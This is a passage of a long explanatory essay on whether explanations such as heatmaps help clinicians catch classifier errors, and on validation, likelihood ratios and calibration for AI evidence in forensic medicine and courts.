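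Abbasi and colleagues also advise using several defences together, and Repetto and colleagues suggest combining explanation methods. The methods should fail under different conditions, whereas Tamang's two detectors failed under the same ones. An auditor could combine a search of the training images, a transplant test for compact triggers and a masking test for diffuse ones, but would have to decide in advance what to do when the tests disagree. At the error rates measured so far, acting on any single alarm would flag many clean films. Requiring all the tests to agree would miss most diffuse triggers, because the transplant test isn't designed to find them.

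## What explanations change in clinicians' decisions

Trials so far give little support to the hope that heatmaps help clinicians notice when a classifier is wrong, although some found that explanations made clinicians more confident. A clinician has only a few minutes with one patient's image, the classifier's score, and perhaps a heatmap, while an auditor who suspects a classifier can spend weeks testing it on thousands of images.

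Four outcomes matter here: diagnostic accuracy, appropriate reliance, the clinician's confidence in the diagnosis, and the time it takes. One can rise while another falls. Diagnostic accuracy is the share of diagnoses that are correct. Appropriate reliance means accepting the classifier's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, stresses that rejecting good advice can harm patients too.

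Clinicians' accuracy can rise even while they catch fewer of a model's errors. Suppose a classifier chooses between two answers, so rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Without an explanation, clinicians accept 80% of the classifier's correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With a persuasive explanation, they accept 90% and 70%.

| Classifier | Clinicians' accuracy without explanation | Clinicians' accuracy with explanation |
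|---|---|---|
| Right for 90 of 100 patients | 77% | 84% |
| Right for 60 of 100 patients | 68% | 66% |

In both rows, clinicians catch 30% of the errors with the explanation and 50% without it. A trial of the better classifier would still report that explanations improve accuracy, but they would do harm at a hospital where the classifier performs worse. A useful trial therefore has to include wrong advice and report those cases separately. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) gave participants only correct advice, so its result can't show whether explanations help anyone catch an error. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could have different effects.

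### A biased classifier with and without heatmaps

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately included bad advice in their study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause of each patient's respiratory failure.

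Baseline accuracy, measured on the first two cases without AI advice, was 73.0% (95% confidence interval, 68.3% to 77.8%). The next six cases came with advice, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heatmaps with the advice and 231 to see the advice alone.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
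|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be chance. They may still have helped, since the upper end of that interval would restore nearly two thirds of the lost accuracy, but they probably didn't come close to full protection.

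The heatmaps from two biased models should have been easy to question. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heatmap highlighted bones instead of lungs. Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios for *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that another model was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people and that its heatmap highlighted body fat.

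Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice such obvious faults and stop relying on the model. Instead, participants diagnosed more diseases patients didn't have. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, but this trial suggests that clinicians may review the logic and still miss the problem.

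The trial was a web survey, so participants could not examine a patient or consult a real colleague. They were also younger than average, and they were not radiologists, who might have read the heatmaps more critically.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser et al., 2024) tested a more informative explanation on dermatologists. The classifier checked for named features, such as grey patterns or thick branched lines, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two melanoma features. The display named the features and outlined where the classifier had found them.

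In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 116 participants diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first without AI, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% without AI (interval 63.8% to 68.7%) and 72.3% with the classifier's diagnosis (70.2% to 74.3%). Adding explanations made little further difference.

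| Outcome | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation | Change and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | +0.9 points (not significant, p = 0.34) |
| Agreement with the classifier | 77.1% | 79.5% | +2.4 points (0.65 to 4.2) |
| Agreement when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | +4.8 points (−1.2 to 10.9) |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | | | +12.25% (9.06% to 15.74%) |
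| Trust in the classifier | | | +17.52% (13.74% to 21.6%) |

The third row matters most for safety. Clinicians accepted about two thirds of the classifier's wrong answers, and the explanations probably didn't reduce that share. They may have increased it, but the interval is too wide to tell.

The reported percentages make the increases in confidence and trust look larger than they were. Average trust rose only from about 6.7 to 7.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. The reported 17.52% is probably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, where a rise from 2 to 4 counts as 100%.

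All participants went through the phases in the same order and had already seen the images when the explanations appeared, so familiarity alone could have made them more confident. The last phase also displayed the classifier's certainty, but this had no visible effect on trust, which averaged 6.95 when the classifier was certain and 6.96 when it wasn't.

Clinicians with more experience of examining skin lesions under magnification tended to gain more from the explanations, but the correlation was only 0.2 (interval 0.02 to 0.37). They may have already known the terms the explanations used. Chanda and colleagues warn that explanations based on one set of terms may put off doctors who learned different ones.

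A 2025 eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, did find an improvement. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images, and their balanced accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with detailed explanations than with standard AI, equivalent to about half an image per dermatologist. This result is compatible with the earlier trial, which was too imprecise to rule out a small benefit. But balanced accuracy alone can't show whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong answers or just accepted more right ones.

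### Brain scans and the wider evidence

Plain heatmaps have helped clinicians less than explanations in medical terms. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant. As in the melanoma study, the conditions came one after another, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

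The same review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these compared counterfactual images with LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation, and the counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, its 118 participants were not experts, and satisfaction with an explanation does not show that a person can use it to catch a mistake.

Another 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covers medicine more broadly. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found that explanations improved it, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. This count gives small and large studies equal weight and combines very different kinds of explanation. Still, if explanations had a large and dependable benefit, more of the studies would have found an improvement.

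The findings on trust are just as mixed. Trust rose in four studies, fell in three and stayed the same in three. In two of the studies where it fell, the explanations accompanied incorrect advice, so trust should have fallen. Average trust is therefore a poor target, and showing that explanations increase it does not show that they make diagnosis safer. Much of the older evidence also comes from doctors' own reports of their attitudes. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (2024), for example, includes a survey that asked physicians in Taiwan whether explanations would increase their trust.

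### Pointing to an area, showing past cases or writing out the reasons

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from the type of explanation. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two types in *Care to Explain?* with 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated assistant that was about as accurate as an expert (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). A local explanation pointed to an area of the X-ray. A global explanation gave more general reasoning and used similar images from earlier examinations (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*).

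In a study with a simulated AI assistant, the type of explanation affected physicians' diagnostic performance and their trust in the advice, even when they were unaware of the effect. A hospital therefore can't choose a display just by asking its staff which one they find helpful. Simulating the assistant let the researchers control what the physicians saw, but the result may not carry over to a real classifier whose explanations are less tidy.

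Language models can write explanations that look more like a colleague's reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to receive advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis alone, the five most likely diagnoses in order, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists made 2,020 assessments in total.

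*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report on the experiment, says that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnostic performance and helped radiologists rely on the AI more appropriately. The list of diagnoses increased the risk that radiologists would follow incorrect suggestions, even though doctors routinely use such lists. This may be because a list gives the reader little to check. Step-by-step reasoning includes claims about the scan, such as "fluid on the left side", which a radiologist can compare with the image.

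Reasoning can help in this way even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. If the model says there is fluid on the left and there isn't, the radiologist has a reason to doubt the answer. But this works only if the false claim is easy to spot, and newer models can write convincing descriptions of images they were never given. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and written cases instead of live practice. Spitzer and colleagues call it a proof of concept and ask for further studies.

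*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) suggests that the best explanation format also depends on the type of error. Radiologists used AI to stage cancer, which means working out how far it has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions but not the logic that turned those lesions into a stage, so they could catch a falsely marked lesion and still miss a mistake in the staging. The type they trusted most followed their own clinical reasoning, but it took more mental effort.

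### Why explanations may fail to expose errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that a visually persuasive explanation may strengthen this tendency. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy well below the baseline, even though they could see the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reports that some studies linked over-reliance to time pressure and to explanations that clinicians found highly reassuring.

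A plausible heatmap can also seem to confirm a diagnosis. If a dermatologist finds a sign of melanoma in the lower left of a mole, where the map is highlighted, they will assume the classifier used that sign, even if it responded to a ruler in the same area. They may then count the classifier's answer as a second opinion. Chanda and colleagues, drawing on Rudin's criticism of post hoc methods, call this problem the interpretability gap.

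Even a careful reader can learn little from explanations that look much the same for right and wrong answers. Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of patients, and its map looks plausible in 90% of those cases and in 80% of the others. Among patients with a plausible map, the chance that the classifier is right is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82

The map should therefore raise the clinician's confidence only from 80% to 82%. Zain and colleagues found this fault in chest X-rays, where the maps for some wrong labels highlighted a real abnormality.

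That can't fully explain what happened with the biased models, because their maps did look different. The participants may not have looked closely, or may not have known what a bright collarbone meant. Jabbour points out in the University of Michigan's account that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Even people who understand such maps in principle may still need a hint, as in Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed experiment with 200 participants.

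Two smaller studies show how hard it is to measure these effects. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), six radiology experts found the explanations helpful but tended to over-rely on the model when it provided them. In *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (2022), radiologists agreed with the model only 46.4% of the time, although it was right for about 75% of the images. The paper still concludes that they relied too much on the model's explanations, because their own explanations didn't differ significantly from the model's for most of its wrong predictions. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this is weak evidence of over-reliance. The low agreement is clearer evidence that the radiologists rejected correct predictions.

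Trust usually drops quickly after an automated system makes mistakes. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (2026) notes that well-designed explanations may partly make up for trust lost through poor reliability. For an unreliable diagnostic classifier, that would be harmful, because the explanations might hide a warning that clinicians would otherwise get from experience.

### Time and attention

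Evidence on how explanations affect clinicians' time is mostly indirect. Clinicians who tried LIME for *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) said the displays could be confusing and slow to use in a busy clinic, especially when they had to work out how several features combined to support a diagnosis. The dermatologists who advised Chanda and colleagues complained that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion. In the eye-tracking study, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points when they disagreed with the AI or the lesion was complex, which the researchers took as a sign of greater mental effort.

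Extra effort may be worthwhile on difficult cases, where errors are likely. It is harder to justify if someone has to interpret a map for every routine scan. A trial could record the minutes spent on each case and the number of errors caught, then compare these results with those of clinicians given the same extra minutes but no explanation.

Developers may also be answering questions that clinicians don't have. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a study that first showed clinicians a prediction from a patient's video, without an explanation, and recorded what they asked. The developers had expected questions about how the system worked internally, but the clinicians wanted to see which parts of the video had raised the predicted risk, so that they could watch those parts again and judge for themselves. This request is sensible, but it carries the same danger as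 a heatmap, because agreeing that a movement looks abnormal doesn't show that the system responded to that movement.

### Validation instead of explanation at the bedside

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that validation addresses worries about reliability better than explanations do. As Chanda and colleagues summarise the argument, developers should test a classifier thoroughly on cases from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on cases from elsewhere. This would show how reliable it is without the problems that explanations introduce, such as confirmation bias.

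Later trials strengthen the case for scepticism about explanations. If clinicians follow a biased model even when its heatmap highlights the wrong part of the body, a hospital can't treat the heatmap as a safety measure. Jabbour recommends validating models carefully to find biased behaviour before clinicians use them.

Chanda and colleagues agree that validation matters but reply that doctors also need reasons to trust a system. They consider explanations in medical terms crucial to improving doctors' performance. But their trial found no significant improvement in accuracy, and the later gain of 2.8 points is modest support for such a strong claim.

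*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* raises a different objection, that a shortcut can inflate accuracy figures. This is a good reason to examine explanations before a classifier is used, when developers can follow up a suspicious map with further tests. It is a much weaker reason to show the map to a clinician who can't run those tests. Better validation can also expose some shortcuts, as when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured accuracy separately for patients with and without a chest drain.

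Santa Clara University's *Beyond Explainability* argues for validated models that are interpretable by design, and warns that post hoc explanations make false outputs seem more trustworthy. Its example is Watson, an AI system that recommended a chemotherapy drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. The drug was only for cancer that had, but Watson cited a study showing that it worked. An interpretable design might have made the mismatch easier to see. However, Chanda and colleagues' melanoma classifier based its diagnosis on named features, and clinicians still accepted about two thirds of its errors.

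Validation also has a limit, because it gives an error rate for a group of patients and the clinician has to decide about one. Good validation on similar patients makes that rate more relevant, but Lunde's count of outcome studies showed that such evidence is scarce. An estimate of the classifier's uncertainty about each image could help, if it has been validated too. Displaying the estimate may not be enough, since doing so made no difference to trust in the melanoma trial. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* describes a stronger use, in which software automatically sends the most uncertain cases to an expert. That would protect patients even when the clinician doesn't notice the warning, but it would miss any case where the classifier is wrong but certain.

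## Forensic medicine and the choice between explanation and validation

Forensic doctors examine bodies, specimens and living people to answer questions for the police and the courts, such as whether a man found in a river drowned, how long ago he died, or whether a young person without papers is an adult. Researchers have trained classifiers for all of these questions, but few if any are in routine use. Tournois, Trousset and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in the practice of forensic medicine*, reviewed 35 studies and found that every system was still in research and development. If a useful system must be at least 90% accurate, or estimate age with an average error of no more than a year, 22 of them fell short. Miziara and Miziara (2026), in *Autopsy Pathology's Paradigm Shift*, still found mostly small retrospective studies from single centres, with little testing at other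 centres.

### Diatoms, maggots and marks on bone

Diatoms are microscopic algae that live in almost all natural water. As *An improved automated diatom detection method based on YOLOv5 framework* explains, a drowning person inhales them and the blood carries a few to organs such as the liver and kidneys. If the person was already dead when they entered the water, their blood has stopped circulating and the diatoms shouldn't get that far. A pathologist usually spends at least 50 minutes searching each smear for diatoms, according to *Research advances in forensic diatom testing*.

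Software can do much of the searching for diatoms. *Artificial Intelligence and Diagnostics in Medicine and Forensic Science* (Lefèvre and Tournois, 2023) describes a detector by Zhou and colleagues that was about twice as fast as human experts and similarly accurate. A later detector, DiatomNet, found 96.8% of the diatoms in its test images, and 96.9% of the objects it marked were diatoms. A detector that marks the position of each supposed diatom needs little further explanation, because the examiner can look at the same spot under the microscope. However, the 96.9% figure depends on how many diatoms the samples contain, and in a liver without any, every object the detector marks is a mistake.

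Maggots help to date a death because their age gives a minimum time since flies reached the body. Hou, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Approach for Species Identification of Forensically Important Sarcophagid flies* that fly species develop at different rates, so naming the wrong species can give the wrong date. In *Assessment of deep convolutional neural network models for species identification*, Apasrawirote, Boonchai and colleagues (2022) trained four networks on 12,000 of their 17,144 microscope images to tell four species apart by the breathing openings at a maggot's rear end. All four networks identified every validation image correctly. The fastest, AlexNet, also identified 95% to 100% of images from the internet and personal contacts correctly, depending on the species.

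The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Apasrawirote and colleagues acknowledge that all the maggots came from laboratory strains, which may vary less than wild ones. They also shuffled the images before dividing them, so pictures of the same maggot may have ended up in both the training and validation sets. They published heatmaps for a few images but didn't test them, for example by covering the highlighted areas.

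They also put the classifier on a public website, where anyone can upload a picture and get a species with a probability. The classifier divides its probabilities among only four species, so a maggot of any other species will still get one of those four names, perhaps with high confidence. This could easily happen, since Hou and colleagues recorded 15 species of flesh fly along one stretch of the Chinese coast, three of them new to the region. *Preliminary Development of Global–Local Balanced Vision Transformer Deep Learning with DNA Barcoding* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2025) pairs an image classifier with a method that identifies species from a short stretch of DNA, which gives a check that doesn't depend on the fly's appearance.

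Cuts from a blade and scratches from trampling can look alike on bone. Lefèvre and Tournois describe a neural network by Byeon and colleagues that distinguished them with an average accuracy of 91%, compared with 63% for specialists. But the test used only 20 experimental marks. If the network got 18 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 70% to 97%. The network may well be more accurate than the specialists, but that range is too wide to establish an error rate for use in a murder trial.

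### Heatmaps of drowned lungs and autopsy photographs

Studies often show heatmaps without testing them, but Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested theirs in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*. They trained three networks on CT scans of the bodies of 313 people, of whom 153 had drowned and 160 had died of other causes. They made the heatmaps with Score-CAM, a method related to Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients. It weights each feature map by the classifier's score when only the area highlighted by that map is visible. Four radiological technologists then outlined signs of drowning, such as fluid in the airways, on 150 images from the 25 drowned people in the test set.

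| Network | AUC | Overlap of map and outlines | Share of the whole map outside the outlines | Share of its hottest part outside the outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.94 | 0.48 | 34% | 20% |
| VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 63% | 38% |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 86% | 81% |

Zeng and colleagues were surprised that the networks with the highest AUCs had the worst maps, and suggested that the larger networks had overfitted a small collection. A simpler explanation is the size of the maps. The last network's map covered everything the technologists had outlined but was about seven times as large, so its overlap couldn't have exceeded 0.14. The researchers acknowledge that differences in size limit the overlap. The choice of cut-off also matters a lot, as the two figures for VGG16 show.

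Overlap doesn't measure faithfulness, so someone would still have to edit the fluid out of the airways and see whether the score fell. A good first case would be the drowning that VGG16 missed, where its map highlighted dry airways but not the fluid-filled ones. The researchers suspect that dry airways are easier for a network to detect because their edges are sharper.

The high AUCs also warrant some caution. The test set contained only 50 bodies, all from one institution. The pathologists had also used the CT scans, along with the autopsy and the police investigation, to decide who had drowned, so the reference diagnoses are not fully independent of the images the classifier analyzed.

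A more recent classifier, *DRDarkNet* (2026), sorts autopsy photographs into six causes of death, including choking, stabbing and gunshot wounds. The paper presents Grad-CAM maps of representative photographs and concludes that the model focuses mainly on injuries, but a few chosen examples are weak evidence for this. The maps also explain only one of the networks inside the classifier, so even if they reflect that network accurately, they could fail to show what determined the final classification.

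### How a forensic case differs from a clinical one

A hospital can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. If a classifier misses pneumonia, the patient gets worse and a doctor orders another scan. In forensic work, there may be no such correction. Miziara and Miziara stress that the autopsy is the reference standard for other methods. If a CT classifier replaces it and the family has the body cremated, nobody may ever learn that the classifier was wrong. The true age of a young person without papers may also stay unknown. An examiner therefore can't rely on past casework to estimate the error rate and has to measure it on cases with known answers.

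The cases used to validate a model have to resemble the one in court. Zeng and colleagues included only bodies examined within two days of death and excluded those with a damaged chest, so their results provide little evidence about a body that has spent three weeks in a river. Decomposition and burns also cause problems for software developed with tissue from living patients, according to Miziara and Miziara. For age estimation, Lefèvre and Tournois give the example of a model tested on people up to age 20, which may not work for anyone older.

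Doctors and patients both want the right diagnosis, but one side in a trial benefits if the method looks unsound. Swofford and Champod (2022), in *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, interviewed 15 people in the American justice system, including three prosecutors. One prosecutor didn't want algorithms for comparing patterns because they would complicate testimony. Another warned against relying on them without evidence that they were valid for the purpose. The third was more receptive but worried about how to explain them to jurors and other lay people.

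### The likelihood ratio in an age case

Suppose a court has to decide whether a young man without papers is an adult. An examiner runs a classifier on an X-ray of his bones, and the score falls in a range that occurs for 30% of adults and 5% of minors. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(score | adult) / P(score | minor) = 0.30 / 0.05 = 6

The score is six times as probable if he is an adult as it is if he is a minor. This doesn't mean that he is six times as likely to be an adult. To work that out, the court also needs the prior odds, which are the odds that he is an adult given all the other evidence:

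posterior odds = prior odds × LR

If the other evidence is evenly balanced, the prior odds that he is an adult are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. If a school record and a teacher's testimony suggest that he is a minor, the prior odds might be 1 to 4. The same X-ray raises them to 1.5 to 1, or 60%, which leaves much doubt. The examiner should therefore report the likelihood ratio of 6 and leave the prior odds to the court, which has heard the rest of the evidence.

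A classifier's own probability combines the two. If its developers trained it on equal numbers of adults and minors, they built in prior odds of 1 to 1, and this X-ray should get a probability of 0.86. If they used three adults for every minor, the same X-ray should get odds of 18 to 1, or 0.95, although the bones are no more mature. When the probabilities are accurate for the training mix, the examiner can recover the likelihood ratio by dividing out the training odds:

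LR = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ (number of adults / number of minors in training)

Published results can give a rough idea of how strong such evidence is. Tournois and colleagues list a 2017 study that used MRI scans to separate minors from adults, with a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 93.2%. If "adult" was the positive result, an "adult" classification has a likelihood ratio of 0.886/0.068, or about 13. This figure averages over all the clear and borderline cases that the classifier labels adult. The ratio for a borderline score could be close to 1, so an examiner who reported 13 for such a case would overstate the evidence.

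### Calibration

A likelihood ratio is well calibrated if it matches the strength of the evidence. In a test on 1,000 adults and 1,000 minors, ratios close to 6 should occur for about six times as many adults as minors, for example 120 adults and 20 minors. If they occur for 120 adults and 60 minors, the correct ratio is only 2, and the system has overstated the evidence threefold.

*From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) describes how examiners calibrate voice-comparison software, which a growing number of forensic scientists use. The examiners collect recordings of known speakers under the conditions of the case, such as a noisy telephone line, and split them into two sets. They use the first set to fit a formula that converts the software's scores into likelihood ratios, and the second to check how well the system performs. For an age-estimation case,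 the equivalent would be X-rays taken on similar equipment of people with documented ages.

The AUC can't reveal poor calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every likelihood ratio would leave the AUC the same but turn a 6 into a 36. One of the measures that Durán and colleagues recommend, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, does detect this. For the age case it is

C = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over adults + average of log₂(1 + LR) over minors]

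Lower scores are better, and a system that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1. A ratio of 6 contributes 0.22 if the person is an adult and 2.81 if the person is a minor. A ratio of 36 for a minor contributes 5.21, so the measure heavily penalises strong evidence that points the wrong way.

Calibration also depends on the comparison group. If minors in the young man's own population mature earlier, and 15% of them rather than 5% get a score in his range, the ratio falls from 6 to 2. With prior odds of 1 to 4, the posterior odds become 1 to 2, so he is more likely to be a minor, whereas the ratio of 6 made him more likely to be an adult. Durán and colleagues warn that if an examiner overlooks a relevant condition, the calibration and validation data may both differ from the case. Validation would then miss the error because both datasets would have the same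 flaw.

### Interpretable models, validated systems and reliable processes

Garrett and Rudin want the criminal justice system to use interpretable models. An interpretable age classifier might rate how far each growth plate (the zone where a young person's bone lengthens) has closed, then add up the ratings. A defence expert could point to a growth plate on the X-ray and dispute its rating. This is a strong argument for using interpretable models in trials, because the defence needs something specific to challenge.

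However, an interpretable algorithm isn't always accessible, because its manufacturer could keep even a simple formula secret. Swofford and Champod (2021) point out in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* that an algorithm can be a black box because the manufacturer claims a trade secret or because the calculation is too complex.

Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *The opacity myth*, take the opposite view. They object to a question in Swofford and Champod's interviews, which described many machine-learning algorithms as black boxes even to their developers. Morrison and colleagues develop forensic systems themselves and say that they do understand how their methods work. They can describe the algorithms exactly and share the software and data. They consider human judgement more opaque, because it depends on an expert's perception and experience and laboratories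 seldom validate it. In their view, a court only needs to understand whether someone has validated the system under conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether it worked well enough. (They add that Rule 702 and the *Daubert* decisions in the United States mention validation but not explainability.)

Their claim to understand the methods is true but incomplete, since knowing how a network is trained doesn't show whether it uses the bones or a tag in the corner of the image. The case for validation doesn't depend on that claim, because an error rate measured under the right conditions is informative even if nobody understands the system.

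Durán and colleagues offer a broader account called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's output if they have good grounds for thinking the system is reliable. The grounds can be technical, such as low error rates and representative data, or scientific, meaning that existing knowledge gives a reason to expect the input to contain the answer. They can also be social, such as peer review, agreed standards and the examiner's certification. Judges and jurors will mostly depend on the social grounds, because the technical details are hard for them to assess.

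Durán and colleagues' test case is a 2016 classifier by Wu and Zhang that supposedly recognised criminals by their faces, with a reported accuracy of 89.51%. Its developers could have explained its answers by pointing to features such as the distance between the eyes, but Durán's team rejects it because no sound theory connects faces to crime and the paper was not peer-reviewed. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the source of a photograph, since law enforcement supplied the photographs of criminals and the others came from the web.

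The paper acknowledges a practical weakness in its account. Nobody has an objective way to weigh the different grounds against each other, and when a manufacturer keeps most of the details secret, the few it discloses can have too much influence. Two reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether to trust the same classifier.

### A shortcut that nobody has noticed

Suppose the age classifier was trained on X-rays of adults from a general hospital and minors from a children's hospital, and nobody has noticed that it relies partly on how the general hospital's films look. The police take the young man to the general hospital. The validation films come from the same two hospitals, so his score still appears to be six times as common among adults. But 30% of minors X-rayed at the general hospital might get that score, the same share as among adults. The true likelihood ratio would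 then be 1, and the X-ray would be worthless as evidence of his age.

If the shortcut caused an obvious mistake, such as a rating of "closed" for a plainly open growth plate, an interpretable design would let the defence expert show the court the error. But as with any concept bottleneck, the shortcut could instead shift the ratings by amounts too small to see on an X-ray, so the expert might check every rating and find nothing wrong.

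Validation would expose the shortcut if it used only X-rays from the general hospital, of both adults and minors. The ratio would come out at about 1 even if nobody found out why, which is an advantage over explanations. Morrison and colleagues ask for this kind of validation when they insist on the conditions of the case. But the examiner has to realise that the hospital matters, and the general hospital needs to have enough X-rays of minors with documented ages.

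Computational reliabilism does less well here than with the face classifier. Bones mature with age, so the scientific ground is sound, but it shows only that the task is possible, not that this classifier uses the bones. Peer reviewers would see the same impressive accuracy as everyone else. The requirement for representative data is the only ground likely to expose the fault, and it is also the core of the case for validation.

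Explanations can still help the examiner decide what "representative" should mean. An age classifier that uses dental X-rays might respond to fillings because adults have more of them. Validation on a typical population would then give the right ratio on average but the wrong one for a 16-year-old with many fillings. If a concept test or an edited X-ray revealed this, the examiner could recalculate the ratio using people with similar teeth. The explanation wouldn't need to be completely faithful, because the new comparison would show whether fillings made a difference.

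### A Canadian tool for disputed court images

A similar gap between test conditions and real cases has held back a tool for judging whether evidence is genuine. In November 2025, the research organisation CIFAR (2025) announced a Canadian project to protect courts from synthetic content. Blakes' *When The Evidence Is The Suspect* (2026) describes a Californian case in which the judge noticed signs of AI manipulation in several exhibits but lacked the time, money and expertise to investigate the rest. Moira Aikenhead, who teaches evidence law, warns in UBC News' *AI in the law* (2026) that courts could also exclude genuine evidence because someone alleges it is fake.

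Maura Grossman, who directs the project with Ebrahim Bagheri, said in paNOW's *Real or fake?* (2025) that existing commercial detectors were opaque and largely unreliable. Her team plans to build a free, open-source alternative in two years. The tool should support human judgement without replacing it, according to CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content*.

The tool runs several detection algorithms on the same item and treats their answers as votes. About halfway through the project, in 2026, Grossman said in Global News' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* that she had tried it in two real situations, and that both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful. An inconclusive result is safer than a confident mistake, but these attempts show that good performance in the laboratory has not yet carried over to real disputes. Two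 attempts are far too few to give an error rate.

Grossman thinks part of the problem is what happens to images before they reach a court. Social media sites compress them and usually strip out the metadata, which records when and how someone made the file. Each time someone forwards the image by email, the data change again, and by the time of a lawsuit three years later the original is probably gone. To validate the tool for such a case, the team would have to put known genuine and synthetic images through the same steps, but the site may have changed its compression in the meantime.

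The court also can't judge from a vote how strong the evidence is. Suppose three algorithms flag an image as synthetic, and each flag on its own has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the algorithms make their mistakes independently, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If all three respond to the same trace in the image, the second and third flags add nothing and the ratio is still 3. To find out which figure is closer to the truth, the team has to test the algorithms together on images with known origins.

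Relying on people or a general-purpose AI model would not solve the problem. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested both on 200 genuine images of legal evidence and 1,200 synthetic ones from six image generators. People did only slightly better than a coin toss. The four AI models were excellent at recognising genuine images but repeatedly missed sophisticated fakes, so a "genuine" verdict from them is weak evidence. If a model answered "genuine" for 98% of genuine images and 60% of fakes, that answer would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The paper recommends capturing images securely and recording their origin, much like the signed record that can protect a hospital scan.

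Grossman told Global News that her team had become more modest about how much a single tool could do, and that solving the problem would also take law, regulation and education. She added that a court will still need someone who can testify about how they reached their conclusion.

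## Explanations and the admissibility of expert and machine evidence

Before a jury in an American court hears expert testimony about a classifier's result, a judge decides whether to admit it. Courts and rule-makers wrote the tests for this decision with human experts in mind and did not mention explainability in any of them. An explanation can still matter, because the side offering the evidence must show that the method worked in this case, and the other side may question whether it did.

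### Frye, Daubert and Rule 702

The oldest test for admitting expert evidence comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision by a federal appeals court in Washington. James Frye, on trial for murder, wanted to use an early lie detector based on blood pressure. The court refused because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and some other states still apply the general acceptance standard.

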